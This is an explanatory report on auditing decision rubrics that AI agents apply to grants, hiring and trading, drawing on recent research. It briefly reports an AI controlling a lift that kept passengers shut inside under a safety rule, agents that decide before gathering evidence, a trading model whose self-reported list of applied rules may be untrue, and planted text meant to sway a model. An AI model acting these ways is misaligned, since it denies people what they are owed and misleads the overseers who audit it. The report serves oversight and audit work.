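# Auditing the written decision rubrics that AI agents apply in high-stakes domains

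## What is a decision rubric, and why give one to an AI agent?

A decision rubric is a written set of criteria, and a rule for combining them, that an organisation uses to make decisions. Each criterion is one condition, such as "the applicant has dependants", which whoever applies the rubric judges to be met, unmet or met to some degree. The combining rule turns those judgments into an outcome using weights, thresholds and absolute requirements. The word "rubric" comes from education, where teachers use rubrics to mark essays. Officials, doctors and lenders have long worked from similar documents.

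Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now read a CV, a letter from an applicant or a day's financial news and judge it against criteria written in ordinary language. Some organisations therefore give a model, here called the applying model, the rubric along with the case, and act on its judgement. People can read, correct and approve the rubric, but they cannot see how the model gets from a particular letter to "met" or "unmet", and this causes most of the difficulty in auditing these systems.

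Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) note in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* that definitions of "AI agent" differ across fields. For their catalogue of 30 widely used agents, they looked for systems that work with little human oversight, break high-level goals into steps, change things in the world through software tools, and handle new and loosely specified tasks. A system that only screens CVs or only trades shares would fail the last condition. The link from judgment to action is what matters for rubrics, so this report uses "agent" for any system in which a model's judgment leads to a trade, a payment or a place on a shortlist without a person first working through the case.

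A decision is high-stakes when a mistake in a single case can do serious harm. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) contrasts such decisions with handwriting recognition and online advertising, the low-stakes tasks that machine learning was essentially developed for; in high-stakes decisions, even one false positive or false negative could be too many. *Confidently Wrong* (2026), which presents its authors' own rules engine, lists immigration eligibility, safety certification, insurance underwriting, benefits entitlement and financial compliance among the areas that AI is entering. In several of these areas, a wrong refusal denies people something they have a right to.

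### A hardship grant

A constructed example shows the parts of a rubric at work. Suppose a local council gives hardship grants by the following rules.

| Part of the rubric | Wording | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute requirement | Lives in the local area | Without it, no grant |
| Criterion | "Substantial" fall in income | 3 points |
| Criterion | Has dependants | 2 points |
| Criterion | No "reasonable" alternative support | 2 points |
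| Criterion | A bill due within 30 days | 1 point |
| Threshold | 5 of 8 points | Grant |

The evidence is whatever the applicant supplies to show these things, such as payslips, a tenancy agreement or a letter about the children. Residence is an absolute requirement rather than a heavily weighted criterion, because no number of points makes up for living elsewhere.

Suppose a local applicant's income has fallen by 18%. She has two dependants, other support to draw on, and no bill due within the month. She scores 3 + 2 = 5 and gets the grant, but only if an 18% fall counts as "substantial". If the model applying the rubric uses 25% as the cut-off, she loses the three points, scores 2, and the council refuses her, even though the rubric's wording is the same.

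### Checklists, points and if-then rules

Most rubrics take one of three forms. A checklist is a series of yes-or-no conditions, and usually all of them must be met. It is easy to follow but strict, since an applicant who narrowly misses one condition fails even if the rest of her case is strong.

A points scale, like the one for the grant, lets strength on one criterion make up for weakness on another. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) reproduces a scale for predicting whether someone will be arrested within three years of leaving prison. Its five terms include adding a point for release between the ages of 18 and 24 and subtracting one for release at 40 or over. A total of 1 corresponds to a 50.0% risk, and a total of 4 to 95.3%.

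The third form is a set of if-then rules. Another of Rudin's examples predicts arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three prior offences. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. If-then rules can also adjust a judgment without settling it. *SHARP* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a trading agent whose instructions include reducing all bullish return estimates by 30% if the VIX (an index of expected stock-market volatility) is above 25.

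The same policy can often be written in more than one form. The hardship grant, for example, can be written as if-then rules: refuse anyone who lives elsewhere; otherwise, grant if income has fallen substantially and the applicant either has dependants or lacks reasonable alternative support; otherwise, grant if the applicant has dependants, lacks that support and has a bill due within 30 days; refuse everyone else. These rules select exactly the same people as the points do. But they make it easier to see that an urgent bill changes the result only for people with dependants, no reasonable alternative support and no substantial fall in income, whereas on the points sheet it seems to help every applicant a little. Of the 16 possible combinations of the four scored criteria, seven reach five points, and six of those seven include the substantial fall in income, so the results depend heavily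 on what counts as "substantial".

Rubrics also differ in how finely they divide the question. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rubrics for language models, distinguishes holistic rubrics, which yield one overall judgment, from analytic rubrics, which score several dimensions separately, and atomic rubrics, in which each criterion is a minimal yes-or-no proposition. "Has dependants" fits the atomic form well. "Substantial fall in income" looks like a yes-or-no item, but the model has to judge how large the fall is before it can answer.

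### From expert systems to language models

Rubrics for decisions about people are older than computers. Rudin traces hand-made scoring systems back at least to the Burgess model of 1928, which gave prisoners points towards a predicted parole violation for being a "ne'er do well" or a "recent immigrant". Physicians have since developed hundreds of scoring systems. From the 1970s, programmers built expert systems, which encoded specialists' knowledge as logical rules. Decision trees learn their rules from data. The CART algorithm of 1984, still a standard method for building them, finds the question that best separates the cases by outcome, splits the cases by their answers, and repeats the process on each group.

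Later machine-learning models were often too complicated for anyone to follow, and a research field developed to explain them afterwards. Rudin argues that this is the wrong approach for high-stakes decisions. The explanation is a second, simpler model that imitates the first. If it imitated the original perfectly, nobody would need the original, so it must be wrong somewhere. If it agrees with the original 90% of the time, users can't trust it for the other 10%. Even when its outputs match closely, it can misrepresent how the original works. In the recidivism data Rudin has worked with, age and criminal history correlate with race, so an explanation could attribute a prediction to race although the original model never used race.

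Rudin thinks the usual defence of opaque models, that they are more accurate, is often untrue when the data are structured, meaning tables of features like age or number of offences that already make sense to a person. On data from Broward County, Florida, the short rule list described above was about as accurate as COMPAS, a proprietary risk score with more than 130 inputs that US courts use in parole and bail decisions. Long input forms are also more prone to error. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, more than half of forms that long will contain a mistake. Rudin grants that interpretable models take more effort and expertise to build, and that companies earn less from a model they cannot keep secret. She still suggests a rule that would ban black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists.

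Language models are useful when a decision depends on text, such as a letter describing someone's hardship, rather than a table of features. *ACT* (Grari, Arni and colleagues, 2025) keeps the structure of a decision tree but makes each branching point a yes-or-no question in plain language, which a model answers by reading the text. In the paper's illustration, a series of such questions about a patient's own account of symptoms leads to a classification of tuberculosis or not. Anyone can follow the path through the questions, but not, in the same way, how the model arrived at each answer.

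Rudin's argument therefore supports rubric-driven agents only in part. Her interpretable models supply their own explanations, which are faithful to what the models compute because a computer can apply a rule like "more than three prior offences" without interpreting it. When a language model applies a rubric, the standard is readable, but the model applying it is a black box. This is still better than a black box with no standard, though how much better is an empirical question.

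### Reasons for writing the criteria down

One reason to use a rubric is that people who know the subject can criticise it before it harms anyone. For example, anyone who reads the Burgess scale can see that it gives a point for being a recent immigrant, and can object. Readers can also spot omissions. COMPAS takes no account of how serious the current crime is, and Rudin suspects that many judges do not know this; they could see it in a published scale. The person concerned can criticise the rubric too. Grari and colleagues include contestability, the ability to challenge a decision by disputing the conditions on which it rests, among the properties a decision model should have. The grant applicant who scores 2 can argue that an 18% fall is substantial, whereas a refusal without reasons would give her nothing specific to dispute.

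Rubrics also allow small repairs. In the SHARP trading system, each rule has its own identifier, so developers can trace losses to a particular rule and change one threshold without rewriting the rest. When Chen and colleagues replaced this structure with free-form reflection, the return on a group of 16 AI and technology stocks fell from roughly +33% to −12%. This is modest evidence, because the comparison covers only one group of stocks and measures profit rather than ease of oversight. The practical advantage is clearer, since a council that wants to help more families can raise the points for dependants and know which line of its policy it has changed.

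A rubric also makes it easier to compare like cases. Its criteria specify which differences between applicants should matter, so two people who meet the same criteria should get the same result, and if they don't, someone can ask why. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) built an experiment on this idea in *Can AI Judge You?*. They gave 210 CVs known patterns of required and preferred qualifications for 14 jobs, had 15 domain experts check the hiring criteria and the intended ranking, and varied demographic cues while holding the qualifications fixed. Without stated criteria, they would have had no agreed basis for ranking one CV above another.

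None of this makes a rubric fair or correct. *ExecRubrics* (2026), which turns grading criteria into program code so that people can inspect them, warns that badly written rules may encode bias, miss valid variations or reward superficial features of a text. Code also cannot check whether support is "reasonable" until somebody defines the word, which is one reason organisations leave at least some of the judging to a model.

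### Rubrics that decide and rubrics that grade

Most research on language models and rubrics concerns a different use, grading the answers of other AI systems. The survey by Chen and colleagues defines a rubric as a set of explicit criteria for assessing model outputs, though it also describes uses in recruitment. A typical example is *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), a test made up of 1,100 legal and financial tasks. Experts wrote 10 to 30 criteria for each task, with weights from −10 to +10. A model checks an AI's answer against these criteria, and the resulting score does not affect any applicant.

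This research is still relevant to decisions about people, because the central step is the same. A model reads a text, compares it with a criterion in ordinary language and returns a verdict. If verdicts on essays shift when someone rewords a criterion without changing its meaning, verdicts on hardship letters may shift too. Researchers have measured such effects far more often in grading than in benefits offices.

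Reassuring benchmark results carry over to agents' decisions less safely than worrying ones. On 101 of the *PRBench* tasks, GPT-4.1 agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other (0.605 against 0.589 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement). But Akyürek and colleagues had told their experts to write binary, objective and self-contained criteria, and a separate set of experts endorsed 93.9% of them. Criteria that rely on undefined words such as "substantial" or "reasonable" would not meet that standard. Benchmark scores also average over many tasks, so some errors cancel out, whereas each applicant gets one decision, and a threshold can turn a single disputed criterion into a refusal. A grader also sees the whole answer it is judging, while an agent deciding about a person sees only the documents that person sent, which may be incomplete or untrue,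 or may contain text planted to sway the model.

### The text and the applied rule

The applicant with the 18% fall was judged by two different rules under one rubric. The council approved the rubric's text, but the applied rule is the pattern of decisions that the rubric, model, prompt, evidence and code produce together. That rule may include a 25% cut-off that appears in no document.

Lawyers know well that a written rule can be ambiguous. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes ambiguity that enters when people write a rule from ambiguity that enters when someone applies it, and points out that even a carefully drafted rule can be read inconsistently in new situations. The paper describes a test in which GPT-4 controlled an imaginary lift under Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, the first of which forbids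 a robot to injure a human being or let one come to harm. When passengers wanted to go to the lobby during a reported epidemic, the model shut the doors and kept them in. It eventually let them out under the same First Law after being told that some time had passed, reasoning that further confinement risked more harm than good.

The rule an agent applies depends on more than the choice of model. Roy and colleagues had four models assess the same CVs using six kinds of question, including pass-or-fail verdicts, numerical scores and comparisons between candidates. Scores generally distinguished better from worse qualifications more reliably than pass-or-fail verdicts did, and the comparisons were sensitive to the order in which the candidates appeared. They therefore treat readiness for use as a property of the whole configured system, not of the language model alone. They also distinguish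 interpreting evidence from changing a rule. The evaluator's task includes recognising that an unusual career satisfies a requirement, but the evaluator may not have the authority to waive that requirement. A hidden 25% cut-off is hard to place in either category, because the model has only interpreted a word but has in effect set a policy that nobody at the council voted on.

An audit has to examine both the written rubric and the rule the agent applies. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines an audit as a systematic, evidence-based process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, to provide assurance that stated information is accurate or that the organisation meets the applicable standards. The paper is about developers of the most advanced AI models, but its definition also fits a council that uses an agent to award grants. It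 uses "verification" for confirming that a specific claim is true and "evaluation" for measuring or analysing how a system and the organisation behind it behave. An auditor can verify the claim "We award grants by this rubric", but not from the rubric alone. The auditor has to give the agent applicants whose incomes have fallen by 15%, 18%, 22% and 30%, and find out how large a fall earns the three points.

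## Which parts of the decision does a rubric leave to the model?

The council's rubric leaves more open than the cut-off for a "substantial" fall in income. Following the same application from the letter to the payment helps to find the other gaps. Suppose the applicant usually earned £1,900 a month but now earns £1,558, 18% less, because her employer cut her hours. Her December payslip, which includes overtime, shows £2,080.

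To gather the evidence, the council can ask every applicant for the same documents, or an agent can search an applicant's file and choose what to open. The model then extracts the facts. This takes some judgment, because a fall in income has to be measured from a starting point. In this case, the applicant's income fell 18% from her usual pay but 25.1% from December, which passes even a 25% cut-off.

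Next the model interprets the criteria, deciding what "substantial" means and whether an applicant's sister who has lent her money before counts as "reasonable" support. Then it judges each criterion, and the points are added up. Software acts on the total by paying the applicant or sending a refusal. Some cases also need an exception. For example, an applicant who has fled her home and is staying with friends in the next district fails the residence requirement, and the rubric has no exception for her situation.

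Organisations can divide these steps between a model and ordinary code in several ways. In a single-verdict design, the prompt contains the whole rubric and the model answers "grant" or "refuse". In a criterion-by-criterion design, the model judges each criterion and code adds up the points. In a question tree, the model answers one plain-language question at a time, and each answer determines the next question. In a facts-only design, the model extracts figures and dates from the documents and code applies the rules.

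| Step | Single verdict | Criterion by criterion | Question tree | Facts only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working out the fall in income | Model, out of sight | Model, usually out of sight | Model, usually out of sight | Model supplies pay figures that anyone can check |
| Fixing the meaning of "substantial" | Model | Model | Model | Council, as a number in the code |
| Judging the criterion | Model, out of sight | Model, as a visible verdict | Model, as a visible answer | Code |
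| Combining the judgments | Model, out of sight | Code | The branches of the tree | Code |
| Making an exception | Model, perhaps without notice | A person, if the code refers the case | A person, if a branch leads to one | A person, if the code refers the case |

### Who adds the points

When a single-verdict model refuses the applicant, an inspector can see the prompt, the documents, the refusal and usually a paragraph of reasons the model wrote. The inspector can't tell from these whether the model treated 18% as too small, overlooked a child or miscalculated. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* describes the same problem in grading, where one overall score gives no basis for a detailed diagnosis. The rubric may also bind the model less than it appears to. *Prosa* (2026), a test of chatbots in Brazilian Portuguese, uses a formula to total yes-or-no verdicts. It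 contrasts this with an older method in which the judge reads the checklist as guidance and then gives a mark from 1 to 10.

Models can combine conditions wrongly even when each condition is simple. *Confidently Wrong* describes tests on rules with exceptions to exceptions. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 decided 61 of 68 cases correctly under an invented law on certifying spacecraft. The testers ran each of the seven failed cases ten times, and the model was wrong all 70 times. Every mistake rejected an eligible case. One pattern behind such errors is that the model does not properly check the alternatives once the main route to eligibility fails. The hardship grant also has an alternative route, under which an applicant without a substantial fall in income qualifies if she has dependants, no reasonable support and an urgent bill. A model that stopped at the income criterion would wrongly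 reject her.

The testers then wrote a longer prompt to correct this weakness. It cut the wrong refusals from seven to four but added 20 wrong approvals. By April most of the original errors had disappeared, though the model's name and version number had not changed. The paper was written by people who sell an alternative to this design, and its figures, which come from a model of last spring, are little guide to today's models. The unannounced change is more worrying for a council, because its combining rule could change between two applicants without anyone editing the rubric.

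A criterion-by-criterion design removes that risk, since code adds 3 and 2 the same way every time. The inspector can also see "substantial fall in income: unmet" and knows what to look into, although the verdict still doesn't show the 25% cut-off. The model may judge all the criteria in one reading or each in a separate reading. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) uses separate readings as its standard method, partly because human raters show a halo effect, in which a good impression on one criterion raises the marks on others. Its main findings, which concern grading essays, chatbot replies and similar texts, held under both methods.

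How the code combines the verdicts seems to matter little in grading. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) kept the criteria and the judgments on them fixed, varied only the weights and groupings, and found no consistent improvement. This doesn't carry over to grants, where the weights are policy decisions about how much having a family counts relative to an unpaid bill. Simple addition also can't express some rules a council might want, such as "count an urgent bill only where there are dependants". *Graph-Structured Rubrics* (2026) points out that most methods leave the relations between criteria to the prompt or to a fixed formula, and proposes turning the rubric into an explicit program before any judging starts. A council could write such rules into that program.

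### A tree that learns its own questions

A council could write a question tree by hand from its if-then rules. For our applicant, the model would answer whether she lives in the area, whether her income has fallen substantially and whether she has dependants. If it answered yes to all three, she would get the grant. If it answered no on income, it would go on to questions about dependants and support, and its answer on support would lead to a refusal. An inspector could identify which answer changed the result.

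Grari and colleagues' Agentic Classification Tree (ACT) instead learns its questions from past cases that are already labelled, for example as "tuberculosis" or "not tuberculosis". It adapts the CART algorithm, replacing numerical cut-offs with questions that a language model answers. Training starts at the top of the tree with an uninformative question: "Based on the provided example, does it belong to the positive class?" The question doesn't define the positive class, so the model's first answers are close to guesses. The researchers chose this starting point because they want the questions to come from the data rather than from the model's prior assumptions about the task.

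The model answers the question for every training text, which splits the texts into a yes group and a no group. A program then measures how mixed each group is, using Gini impurity. If a share p of a group has one label and the rest have the other, the impurity is 1 − p² − (1 − p)². It is 0 when every text has the same label and 0.5 when the labels are evenly split. The question's score is the average impurity of its two groups, weighted by their size. For example, suppose 300 of 600 patients have tuberculosis, and the model answers "yes" for 240 of them and for 60 of the others. Each group is then 80% one label, so each has an impurity of 1 − 0.64 − 0.04 = 0.32, down from 0.5 before the split.

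The impurity score measures how good a question is but doesn't show how to improve it. To find improvements, the system gives the model up to 50 correctly sorted and 50 wrongly sorted texts from each group and asks what distinguishes them. Another call to the model uses this comparison and the impurity score to criticize the question, and a tool called TextGrad rewrites the question in response. The cycle repeats up to 20 times in the main experiments. The system keeps the version with the lowest impurity, then repeats the process on each of the two resulting groups until a group is pure or the tree reaches its maximum depth, usually two to four questions. Each path ends with the label that most of its training texts have.

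In the worked example on tuberculosis, the empty question scored 0.495. The first revision asked about severe symptoms such as coughing blood, weight loss or high fever, and scored 0.470. The next asked only about coughing blood, and scored 0.468. These improvements are small, so the tree depends on several questions in sequence. To keep the questions readable, the researchers allow at most two "ands" or "ors" in each and forbid vague words such as "might". Each new case starts at the top of the tree, and the model's answers determine its path to a label. In trees four questions deep, a patient's description passed through about three questions on average.

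Grari and colleagues tested ACT on five sets of texts: patients' accounts of their symptoms, possible spam emails, possible attempts to get round a chatbot's safety rules, bank customers' records written as short profiles, and film reviews. For the symptoms, spam, bank and film sets, they trained on 600 texts and tested on another 600. They compared ACT with methods including a prompt that asks for step-by-step reasoning, DSPy (which automatically searches for good worked examples to put in the prompt), a CART tree that splits on the frequency of single words or short phrases, and BERT, an older language model that they retrained for each task.

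| Test accuracy (%) | Step-by-step prompt | DSPy | Word-based CART | ACT | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symptoms | 62.3 | 65.1 | 78.8 | 72.8 | 90.3 |
| Spam | 89.4 | 97.2 | 92.7 | 99.0 | 99.5 |
| Attempts to evade safety rules | 84.5 | 90.4 | 92.8 | 93.4 | 98.4 |
| Bank customers leaving | 49.8 | 54.1 | 63.2 | 65.2 | 71.7 |
| Film reviews | 94.1 | 95.2 | 66.8 | 95.1 | 90.2 |

The prompt-based figures are averages over four small language models, and ACT's are for its best settings. On average, ACT beats DSPy by 4.7 percentage points, so breaking a decision into readable questions improved on the prompts in these tests. On the symptom task, however, it scores below a tree that splits on single words, and 17.5 points below BERT, which offers no readable path. With GPT-4.1 Mini, a stronger model, ACT narrowed the gap by reaching 82.3%. The medical task was only to tell tuberculosis from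 allergic sinusitis, which is much easier than diagnosing a patient who could have anything. ACT's questions include five symptoms found in standard medical sources but omit four others from those sources, including chest pain and loss of appetite.

A reader can't see how the model interprets the text at any question. This may not matter much for "coughing up blood", since the reader can check the patient's words. It matters more for "severe pain", another of ACT's symptoms, because the model has to set a cut-off, as it does for a "substantial" fall in income. A wrong answer near the top of the tree also sends the case down the wrong branch, and later questions may not correct the error, whereas on a points scale the other criteria could still make up for it.

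Learned questions can also reproduce the habits of a council's caseworkers, because ACT chooses questions that separate the labels in past cases. If caseworkers had been more generous to people who wrote through a solicitor, training could produce a readable tree containing the question "Does the letter come from a solicitor?", which has nothing to do with hardship.

### When the model only reads out facts

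In a facts-only design, the model returns two numbers, £1,900 and £1,558. Code computes the 18% difference and compares it with a cut-off that the council has had to write down. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2025) describes this division of labour for public agencies, in which the language model handles varied ordinary writing and symbolic code does the reasoning that someone may later need to verify. In *Confidently Wrong*, a model also drafts the code from the legal text. The paper describes this as moving uncertainty from when the decision is made to when the rules are written. Experts can then test the rules before they affect anyone.

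The company's engine answered all 225 of the company's own test cases correctly, but the paper acknowledges that this follows from deriving the expected answers from the same fixed rules the engine runs. In a better test, on 949 legal questions from an existing benchmark, the engine was significantly more accurate than each of three leading models. Neither result shows that the coded rules are the rules a council should have.

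The model also has some discretion over the facts. If it returns £2,080 as the applicant's previous pay, the code will accept that figure and compute a 25.1% fall. The council can reduce this risk by defining previous pay, for example as the median of the six payslips before the change, and an inspector can check the figures against the payslips. A model may also write the refusal letter. The *Neuro-Symbolic Framework* paper observes that existing systems of this kind check the decision and its rules, but not whether the explanation sent to the applicant meets legal requirements.

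### Which documents the agent opens

So far the evidence has been a fixed bundle, but an agent may have access to a folder of payslips, bank statements and letters, and decide which to open and when it has seen enough. It will find no fall in income if it opens the two latest payslips, both for £1,558, but a fall of 25.1% if it opens December's and the latest. Either way, it may apply a sound rubric correctly to what it has read, and every verdict in its record will look justified.

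Bi, Wang and Ma (2026), in *Not Until the Evidence Says So*, studied this stage using official investigations of transport and chemical accidents and vehicle defects. The model sees a few opening items and a list of neutral titles for the rest. It can request up to 12 items at a time over at most 15 turns. It must finish by either closing the case with a cause or leaving it open and naming what is missing. Gemini 3.8 Flash identified the right cause in 84% of the 64 main test cases. It also closed 17 of the 41 cases the investigators had left undetermined.

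The researchers then made two versions of 23 cases with an established cause, one without the items that supported the conclusion and one without the same number of other items. Gemini closed 93% of the cases when the supporting items were removed and 100% when they were kept. The sample is small, and another model chose which items counted as support, so some files may still have held sufficient evidence. The test would be easy to repeat on grants by removing the payslips and checking whether the agent still awards three points for income.

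Weaker models show related habits. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) tested whether agents use their own judgments of what they have found to decide when to stop searching. When the researchers allowed one small model, Qwen3-8B, to answer without evidence, it stopped earlier, but it did so regardless of the evidence. On 55% of questions where the source would have worked after three failures, it answered before seeing any real result. *DoGBench* (2026) cites an earlier benchmark in which search agents answered before gathering enough evidence in 76.5% of runs. *When Agents Commit Too Soon* (2026) describes agents that settle on one reading early and follow it for the rest of the run, while their record looks coherent throughout. None of these studies involves decisions about people, but an agent that reads "hours cut" in a letter and then looks only for confirmation would behave the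 same way.

*Before Agents Decide* (Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan, 2026) argues that designers should ask whether the evidence is ready for the decision, and that missing documents are only part of the problem. An agent may also need to rearrange its evidence, for instance by sorting the payslips by date, or to try something and observe the response, for instance by entering the applicant's details in a benefits calculator to see what other support she could claim.

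A rubric can take some of this choice away from the agent. *Trace2Eval* (2026), a system for grading programs written by AI agents, specifies the evidence needed for each criterion. The source code is enough for seven of the 11 criteria, but for the other four the grader must run the program or look at what it displays. The system also collects the evidence several times independently. The council could likewise specify in its rubric that the income criterion requires six consecutive payslips. Its decision record, meaning everything it stores about one decision, should list the documents that were available as well as those the agent opened, because otherwise an inspector can't tell if the agent ignored a payslip.

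### Neither yes nor no

Some files don't support a decision either way, for example because a payslip is missing, or because the letter mentions three children and the tenancy agreement two. If the rubric allows only "grant" and "refuse", the model has to choose one, and its answer won't show that the file was inconclusive. The output format matters as well as the wording. In the experiments by Rao and Callison-Burch, one version of a judge had no "cannot assess" option, so it could not abstain, however thin the evidence.

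Decision systems usually handle uncertain cases with a confidence threshold. The model learns to answer yes or no, and software withholds any answer whose probability is too low. *Auditable Decision Models with Learned Abstention and Real-Time Steering* (Chandrasekaran, 2026) describes a model that also learns from examples when to defer, by answering TBD instead of YES or NO. The training material consists largely of pairs of sentences. For example, the statement that a manager approved one new project doesn't establish that she approved all of them, so the right label is TBD. The system still applies thresholds afterwards, and returns TBD if no answer reaches its required probability. Because these thresholds are set outside the model, an organisation can make the system more cautious without retraining it, and can record the change as a change of policy.

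The model was right on 82.6% of 44,597 test examples. It should have deferred on 14,064 of them, but it answered YES to 1,729 of these and NO to 1,143, about a fifth in total. It also deferred on 2,878 examples that it could have decided. Its average confidence in the unjustified YES answers was 0.74, so a modest confidence threshold would let many of them through. The author works for a company, and the tests used short texts and no applications from real people. Still, the tests show that deferral is a judgment the model can get wrong, and a council would have to measure the error rate on its own cases.

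A model can also defer too often. Bi and colleagues trained a small model to leave cases open when the evidence was insufficient. It left open 93.5% of the undetermined cases, but closed only 44.9% of those it should have closed. When it left a case open, it named the specific missing evidence only 32% of the time. An applicant who is told only "insufficient evidence" doesn't know that she needs to send, for example, her October payslip.

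The rubric therefore has to define what triggers a deferral and what happens next. The council might ask for a document, pass the file to a caseworker or refuse for lack of proof, with very different consequences for the applicant. Chandrasekaran lists rejection by default among the options, which in a hardship scheme would mean refusing an applicant because the council is uncertain. The rubric should also name who takes the referred cases, how soon they must decide, and whether they may waive a requirement for someone like the woman who fled her home.

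Passing the file to a second model is cheaper than passing it to a person, but it offers limited protection because the second model may make the same mistake. Rao and Callison-Burch examined the most confident errors of Jev, a classifier that returns probabilities without written reasons. When language models judged the same items, 96.0% of their verdicts repeated Jev's wrong answer, compared with about 50% expected if the errors were independent.

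### What the stricter designs lose

The more of the decision a council moves into code, the less its system can respond to cases that nobody foresaw. A single-verdict model that reads about the applicant who fled might waive the residence requirement, which was never meant for her. It might also waive the requirement for someone who merely writes well. Facts-only code rejects both applicants unless it refers them to a person.

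Splitting a judgment into criteria can also make it less accurate. *CriterAlign* (2026) tested methods of judging which of two AI-written programs people would prefer. One overall verdict was right 60.4% of the time, while scoring each program on separate criteria and adding the results was right only 47.5% to 49.6% of the time. Comparing the two programs side by side on each criterion raised accuracy to 61.8%, and the paper's refinement of this method reached 66.3%. A grant scheme cannot simply adopt this method, because it judges each applicant against a standard rather than against another applicant.

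Criteria that are hard to code tend to be replaced by proxies. "No reasonable alternative support" might become "less than £500 in savings", which is easy to check but ignores both the sister's loans and the fact that another applicant's £600 is set aside for a funeral. The council may still prefer the proxy because it is at least the same for everyone, but it should approve the change as a new rule rather than as a technical detail.

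Or the programmers may leave the criterion out because they can't code it. The remaining criteria give 3 points for a substantial fall in income, 2 for dependants and 1 for an urgent bill, so if the threshold stays at five, an applicant needs both the fall in income and the dependants to qualify. Under the original rubric, an applicant without dependants qualified with exactly five points if she had a substantial fall in income and no other support. Now she can't qualify, even if she has lost her whole income.

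## Where do agents' rubrics come from, and what happens when they change?

When the council's programmers leave out the criterion on alternative support, they change the rubric, even if they consider it a coding decision. An auditor who finds the change will want to know who made it, why, and which applicants it affected. How easily anyone can answer depends partly on where the rubric came from.

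### Experts, past decisions and the agent itself

An auditor can ask the experts who wrote a rubric to explain it, for example by asking a doctor why she included a criterion about chest pain. But expert-written rubrics are expensive. The survey by Chen and colleagues gives the example of HealthBench, a test of medical chatbots for which 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria covering 5,000 conversations. It costs less to have a model draft the criteria and experts correct the draft once.

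Other rubrics come from past decisions, like the question trees that ACT learns from labelled cases. The survey describes methods that turn court judgments into checklists, and others that have a model compare preferred and rejected answers and write down the differences. Such rubrics can work well. Harada and colleagues (2025), cited in the survey, started with a minimal rubric and repeatedly revised it where its scores differed from people's, until it matched a handwritten one. But a criterion derived this way may have no justification except that it fits past decisions, including any bad habits of the caseworkers who made them.

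Some agent systems revise their own rubrics based on the results of their decisions. In these systems, a model writes each edit, and the recorded reason for the edit is a model's account of what went wrong. A well-documented example is the trading agent SHARP, developed by Chen and colleagues at Morgan Stanley and three universities, who are a different team from the survey's.

### How SHARP revises its trading rules

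Every rule in SHARP has four parts. One of its starting rules looks like this:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Identifier | temporal_priced_in |
| Category | Temporal discounting, for news that the share price may already reflect |
| Condition | The stock has moved more than 3% in the direction of the news over the past five trading days |
| Action | Reduce the strength of the signal from this news by 70% |

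The applying model reads the rules along with a stock's recent news, its recent prices and a few market indicators. It returns an expected return, a confidence between 0 and 1, and the identifiers of the rules it reports applying. Code multiplies the expected return by the confidence, ranks the 16 stocks in the sector, buys the top five and sells the bottom five short, which is a bet that their prices will fall. The model carries out the rules itself, so "reduce by 70%" is an instruction to the model rather than a calculation in code. Its list of applied rules is also self-reported and may be untrue.

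The starting rubric has six general rules taken from ordinary financial commentary, and one to four more for each sector. To revise it, the system replays four months of trading under the current rules. An attribution agent, also a language model, then examines the 20 worst days together. It keeps only errors that occur on at least three of those days, so that one unlucky day doesn't produce a new rule. In the paper's example, the portfolio lost 2.31% on 16 May 2025. The model had predicted a 5% rise for Nvidia because of strong demand for AI chips, but the shares had already risen 16.1% in five days, and they fell 2.8% instead. The attribution agent counted 17 such cases, in which the model made too little allowance for a recent rise.

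An evolution agent then proposes up to three edits, each adding, removing or modifying one rule. In the example, it proposed a larger discount for news that the price already reflects, less weight for analysts' upgrades, and less weight for unrelated news around earnings reports. The rubric cannot exceed 18 rules. Once it has 12, the agent is instructed to remove a rule for each one it adds.

The system tries the revised rubric on a separate month of data. It accepts the revision if the return is no more than half a percentage point below the best so far, which allows some edits that don't help immediately. After five rounds, it freezes the rubric that did best in that month for two months of testing.

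The test passes or fails all of a round's edits together, so a harmful edit can be accepted alongside two useful ones.

### What the trading results show

Chen and colleagues tested SHARP on three sectors of 16 stocks each: AI and technology, biotechnology, and consumer businesses such as shops, restaurants and travel firms. They used three "walk-forward" windows, starting two months apart, each with four months for revising the rules, one for validation and two for testing. The test periods cover about 122 trading days between September 2025 and March 2026. Each window started with the same initial rules. Each new position cost 0.05%.

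| Total return in the test periods (%) | AI and technology | Biotechnology | Consumer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, starting rules | 7.3 | −8.7 | 3.1 | 0.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini, revised rules | 33.2 | 12.7 | 16.8 | 20.9 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, starting rules | −6.4 | 6.2 | −12.9 | −4.4 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, revised rules | 22.9 | 17.8 | −0.5 | 13.4 |
| FinCon with GPT-4o-mini | 14.8 | 18.8 | 14.0 | 15.9 |
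| Random choice of stocks | −8.4 | −7.8 | −7.7 | −8.0 |

Revising the rules improved returns for both models in all three sectors. The starting rules did better than random trading, which loses about 8% because of trading costs, but not by enough to be useful. FinCon, an older trading agent, revises its investment beliefs as free text.

Chen and colleagues tested which parts of SHARP mattered by changing one component at a time in the AI and technology sector. With GPT-4o-mini, single-rule edits returned 33.2%, while leaving the rules alone returned 7.3%. Without the attribution agent, the return was 7.1%, so edits that didn't start from a diagnosis of the losses did no better than leaving the rules alone. The free-rewriting version mentioned earlier lost 12.1%, although it had the same initial rules, diagnoses and validation month. In an example with GPT-4.1-mini, five rounds of free rewriting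 turned the rules into paragraphs of advice. The discount for volatile markets went from 30% to "about 40%", and nothing linked the new figure to any particular loss. Free text makes changes much harder to trace, but it doesn't always perform worse, since FinCon beat SHARP in biotechnology.
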